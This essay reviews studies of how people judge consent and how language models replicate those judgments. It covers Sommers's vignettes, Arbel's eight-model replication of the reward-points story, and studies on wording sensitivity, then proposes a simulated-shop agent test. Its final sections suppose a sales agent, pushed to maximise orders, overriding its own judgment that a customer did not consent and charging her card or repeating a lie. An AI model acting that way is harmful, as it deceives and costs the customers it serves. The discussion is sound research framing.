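Sommers tested whether respondents meant only that Ellen had said yes (a token of consent) by comparing three women who all agreed to sex. On a seven-point scale, people rated consent at 5.5 for a woman whose partner had lied about being married, 3.9 for one who was extremely drunk, and 3.2 for one whose partner had threatened to reveal her secret. If people had been judging only whether each woman said yes, the three ratings should have been about the same.

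People also seem to think that a patient's agreement reduces the punishment a surgeon deserves, even if he got it by lying. In another story, a surgeon fixes a patient's bunion during an ankle operation, knowing that she will have to pay for it herself. Respondents thought he deserved less punishment if he had lied to get her agreement than if he had gone ahead after she said no. This is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks the patient consented in neither case could still find it worse to ignore an explicit refusal.

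Most people think some lies undermine consent. When a man got into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and pretended to be his brother, the average consent rating was only 26. She wanted sex at that moment as much as Ellen did, so people can't be judging consent only by whether someone was willing at the time.

Sommers suspected that people care whether a lie is about what someone is agreeing to, and tested this with 604 participants. In one story, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. In one version, the professor falsely says that the students will learn something new. In the other, he says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. Participants thought the first lie mattered more to Brett, yet they saw less consent after the second. This resembles the criminal-law view mentioned earlier, that only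 lies about the act itself invalidate consent.

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, looked at capacity instead. Their 364 participants read about someone who said yes to surgery, sex or a police search. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of consent was 6.0 when the person thought the decision through, 6.4 when they were able to but didn't bother, and 4.8 when they were completely incapable of weighing it up. Participants thought the careless person was less likely to have made the right choice, which shows that they did notice the carelessness.

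In a second experiment, participants were told explicitly that the careless patient had chosen wrongly, for example on impulse or under peer pressure. They rated the validity of consent at 6.2 for the careful patient, 5.9 for the careless one and 5.2 for the one who lacked capacity. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. So for most people, lacking the capacity for autonomous choice makes consent less valid, while failing to use it makes little or no difference. But even the patient without capacity scored above the midpoint of 4, although no hospital should rely on his agreement.

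### Steve's reward points

In another story from Sommers's experiment, Steve needs to spend a little more at a shop to earn a free trip to Europe, so he orders a $50 toy that he plans to give to charity. In one version, the salesperson tells him he is buying a bicycle, but a camera arrives. In the other, the salesperson falsely says the purchase will earn reward points. Steve cares about the points but hardly at all about the toy.

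Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, put this story to eight language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral Medium and Qwen 3 Max. The models answered as 202 invented characters, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Protestant homeowner who leans Democrat, which gave 1,616 judgments in the main condition. Arbel randomly assigned each character to one version of the story. Each session included only that version and started without memory of the others, so Arbel could treat it as a separate participant, and a model couldn't adjust its answer to one version to fit its answer to the other.

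The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, with Arbel's figures for Sommers's human participants.

| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Was there consent? People | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Was there consent? Models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Did it matter to Steve? People | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| Did it matter to Steve? Models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

Like people, the models judged that the lie about the points mattered more to Steve but undermined his consent less. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern for consent, both with the characters and when Arbel left them out. The exception was GPT-5 Chat in one condition and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other.

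This is good evidence that the models distinguish the two kinds of lie, but the 1,616 judgments are less independent than they might seem, because the eight models probably learned from much of the same text. Sommers's article also prints the story in full, so some models' training data may have included both the story and the finding. Arbel accepts that such leakage is possible. Recall alone doesn't explain the results, though, because a model that was reproducing the article's main finding should have rated consent much higher.

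The models ranked the two lies in the same order as people did, but the average ratings matter more than the ranking if someone needs a yes or a no. After the lie about the points, people's average was above the midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards saying that Steve had consented. The models' average was far below the midpoint, so they leaned towards saying that he had not.

Arbel guesses that training models to be safer and more polite also makes them less likely to judge that someone consented, but says the experiment can't show this. Another possibility is that the models have learned the principle, common in legal and philosophical writing, that fraud defeats consent. Their ratings of how much the lies mattered were close to people's, so the difference in consent judgments doesn't seem to come from using the whole rating scale differently.

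Another of Arbel's replications suggests that the models don't always rate consent near the bottom when someone has lied. In that story, a company promises a customer that there are no fees, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 per payment. The models' ratings of consent to the fee were about midway between those of ordinary people and people with legal training. This fits the idea that legal writing has influenced the models, though it doesn't rule out an effect of safety training. Arbel suggests comparing models before and after safety training, which could help separate the two explanations.

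A fixed adjustment would not correct the models' ratings, because the errors run in different directions. In the story about Steve, the gap between the models' two consent ratings was about a third of the gap in people's ratings. In a replication about negligence, people blamed someone more for skipping a precaution that most others take, and the effect was almost twice as large in the models. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters.

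### Earlier models and small changes in wording

Researchers also found exaggerated effects in older models. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments, including Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's work on consent, with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat. How well the models matched people varied by experiment, and GPT-4 was the closest overall.

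The models' answers also tended to vary less than people's. One of the experiments concerned a company chairman who didn't care whether his plan harmed or helped the environment. When the plan harmed it, 82% of people said he had caused the harm intentionally, and when the plan helped, 23% said he had helped intentionally. For three of the four models, the figures were 100% and 0%.

Uniform answers from a model would be misleading about consent, because people often disagree about it. In one of Sommers's stories, a man lies about having HIV and infects his partner. Respondents rated her consent at 49 out of 100 on average, but their ratings varied widely, and about half thought she had not consented. A model that answered 49 every time would match the average but hide this disagreement.

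A more basic worry is that models match people on familiar stories without following what the stories mean. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier studies and changed a few words in each. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to 4. Three of the changes show the problem:

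| Change in wording | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" or "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" or "shave" him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" or "rats" | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

Across all 30 descriptions, the new wording moved people's average ratings by 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini's and 0.8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Ratings from Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on results from psychology experiments, moved by about 1.2 points, but not always on the same descriptions as people's.

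Schröder and colleagues infer that models respond to how similar two texts look rather than to what they mean. That fits the two GPT models well but is too strong a claim about language models in general. GPT-4o-mini did react to the rats, and some of the new descriptions were strange enough to divide people too, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". The more recent models in Arbel's study clearly responded to the change in Steve's story, since their judgments of how much the two lies mattered to him differed more than people's did. Neither study included any model released in 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to current systems.

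The test would still be worth repeating with stories about consent, where the right judgment often depends on a single word. If Ellen "is happy" to sleep with married men instead of refusing to, Frank's lie hardly affects her decision, so a model's rating of her consent should rise. A model that gave both stories the same rating would be poor at judging consent, even if its rating of the original story had matched people's.

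### Which standard a model should match

How good the models' answers are depends on whether they should match ordinary people's judgments, the law or philosophers' views, which all differ in the case of Steve's reward points.

Ordinary people tend to say that Steve consented. Under American contract law, as summarized in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a contract is generally voidable if one side got the other's agreement by fraud, so the order stands unless Steve cancels it. On Bromwich and Millum's account, his consent was never valid if the salesperson had reason to think that the points mattered to him, and Dougherty's broader view has the same implication. The shop then had no permission to take his $50, whether or not he complains.

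The models' average of 2.4 is closest to the philosophers' answer. But the models also saw slightly more consent in this case than after the lie about the camera, even though the points mattered more to Steve. Ordinary people rank the two cases this way, so the models seem to have combined their standard with the philosophers'.

Courts don't follow a single standard either. Sommers describes two New York cases from the late nineteenth century. John De Leon tricked a young woman into boarding a ship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. The court held that his deceit cancelled her consent to board and that he had kidnapped her. Two years later, another court considered the case of a man who had boarded a ship to Mexico expecting railway work at $35 a month, when the real wage was one Mexican dollar. It called the deception "a shabby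 trick, but not a crime".

Courts sometimes leave the meaning of consent to ordinary people. When jurors at Bill Cosby's sexual assault trial asked for the legal definition, the judge told them to decide for themselves what the word meant.

The right standard for a model depends on what it is used for. A company that wants to know how customers will understand a notice needs ordinary people's views, so the models' low ratings are a defect for this purpose. Arbel suggests that judges could similarly use models to check their own impressions of what the public thinks. Under this proposal, people would still decide what the law should require.

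A chatbot that advises Steve about a refund needs accurate information about the law where he lives. Advice that matches ordinary people's judgments of consent could do real harm. One of Sommers's respondents described a doctor who had lied to them about insurance cover. The respondent thought they might have grounds to sue, but felt they had still consented of their own free will. A chatbot that gave the ordinary judgment might confirm that they had consented and leave them with the bill.

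For an AI agent that has to decide whether someone's agreement permits it to act, the philosophical standard is the best of the three, at least where someone has lied. The main argument for the ordinary standard comes from the legal theorists Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld, who think that criminal law loses its authority when it departs too far from the community's sense of justice. Similarly, an agent might baffle users if it refused to act on agreements that look fine to them. Sommers replies that a community can be wrong, and that the ordinary view applies one list of important facts to everybody. The reply is convincing in Steve's case, because the purpose of asking him is to let him decide by what he cares about, and he cared about the points.

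A stricter standard is not always better, because a model that counted consent only after careful thought would overrule competent adults who like to decide on a whim. Ordinary people reject that requirement, and so do Bromwich and Millum in the case of Dawn, who gave up on her consent form.

An agent can often avoid choosing between standards. If the shop's agent finds out that the salesperson misled Steve, it can tell him that the toy earns no points and ask whether he still wants it. If he says yes, he has consented by any of the three standards, and if he says no, the agent can cancel the order.

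### From ratings to conduct

Even a model that judged every story correctly might handle a real customer badly. Steve's story states that the salesperson lied and that Steve wanted the points, but an agent running the shop's checkout would have to notice that it is Saturday, find the rule that weekend purchases don't count, and connect that rule with something Steve mentioned ten minutes earlier.

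The agent may also have a reason to ignore its own judgment that someone hasn't consented. A model rating a story loses nothing by answering that Steve didn't consent, but a sales agent told to complete as many orders as possible would lose a sale by acting on the same judgment. Like a person, it could condemn the salesperson's lie in a survey and still tell the same lie at work.

The features that make Arbel's experiment well controlled also make it unlike an agent's work. In each session, the model judged a single story with no history behind it, while an agent in the middle of a long task still has its earlier messages and mistakes in its context. In the main condition, the model also answered as a character such as Mary Alvarez, which a checkout agent has no reason to do. A rating of 2.4 also doesn't show how low an agent's estimate of consent has to fall before it stops and asks.

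Researchers could study a language model's judgment and conduct together by having it act as an agent in a simulated shop. A customer says she is buying a toy only for the points, and a human colleague has assured her that it qualifies. The promotion's rules, which the agent can open, exclude weekends. The researchers would record whether the agent reads the rules, corrects the colleague, and charges the customer's card. They would then ask a fresh session of the same model to rate her consent.

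If the agent reads the rules but still charges the card, and the fresh session rates her consent at 2, the model can recognise the problem but doesn't act on it. If the agent never opens the rules, it hasn't checked for the problem, and better judgment about finished stories wouldn't help. A second version, in which the purchase does earn points, would show how often the agent bothers customers unnecessarily.
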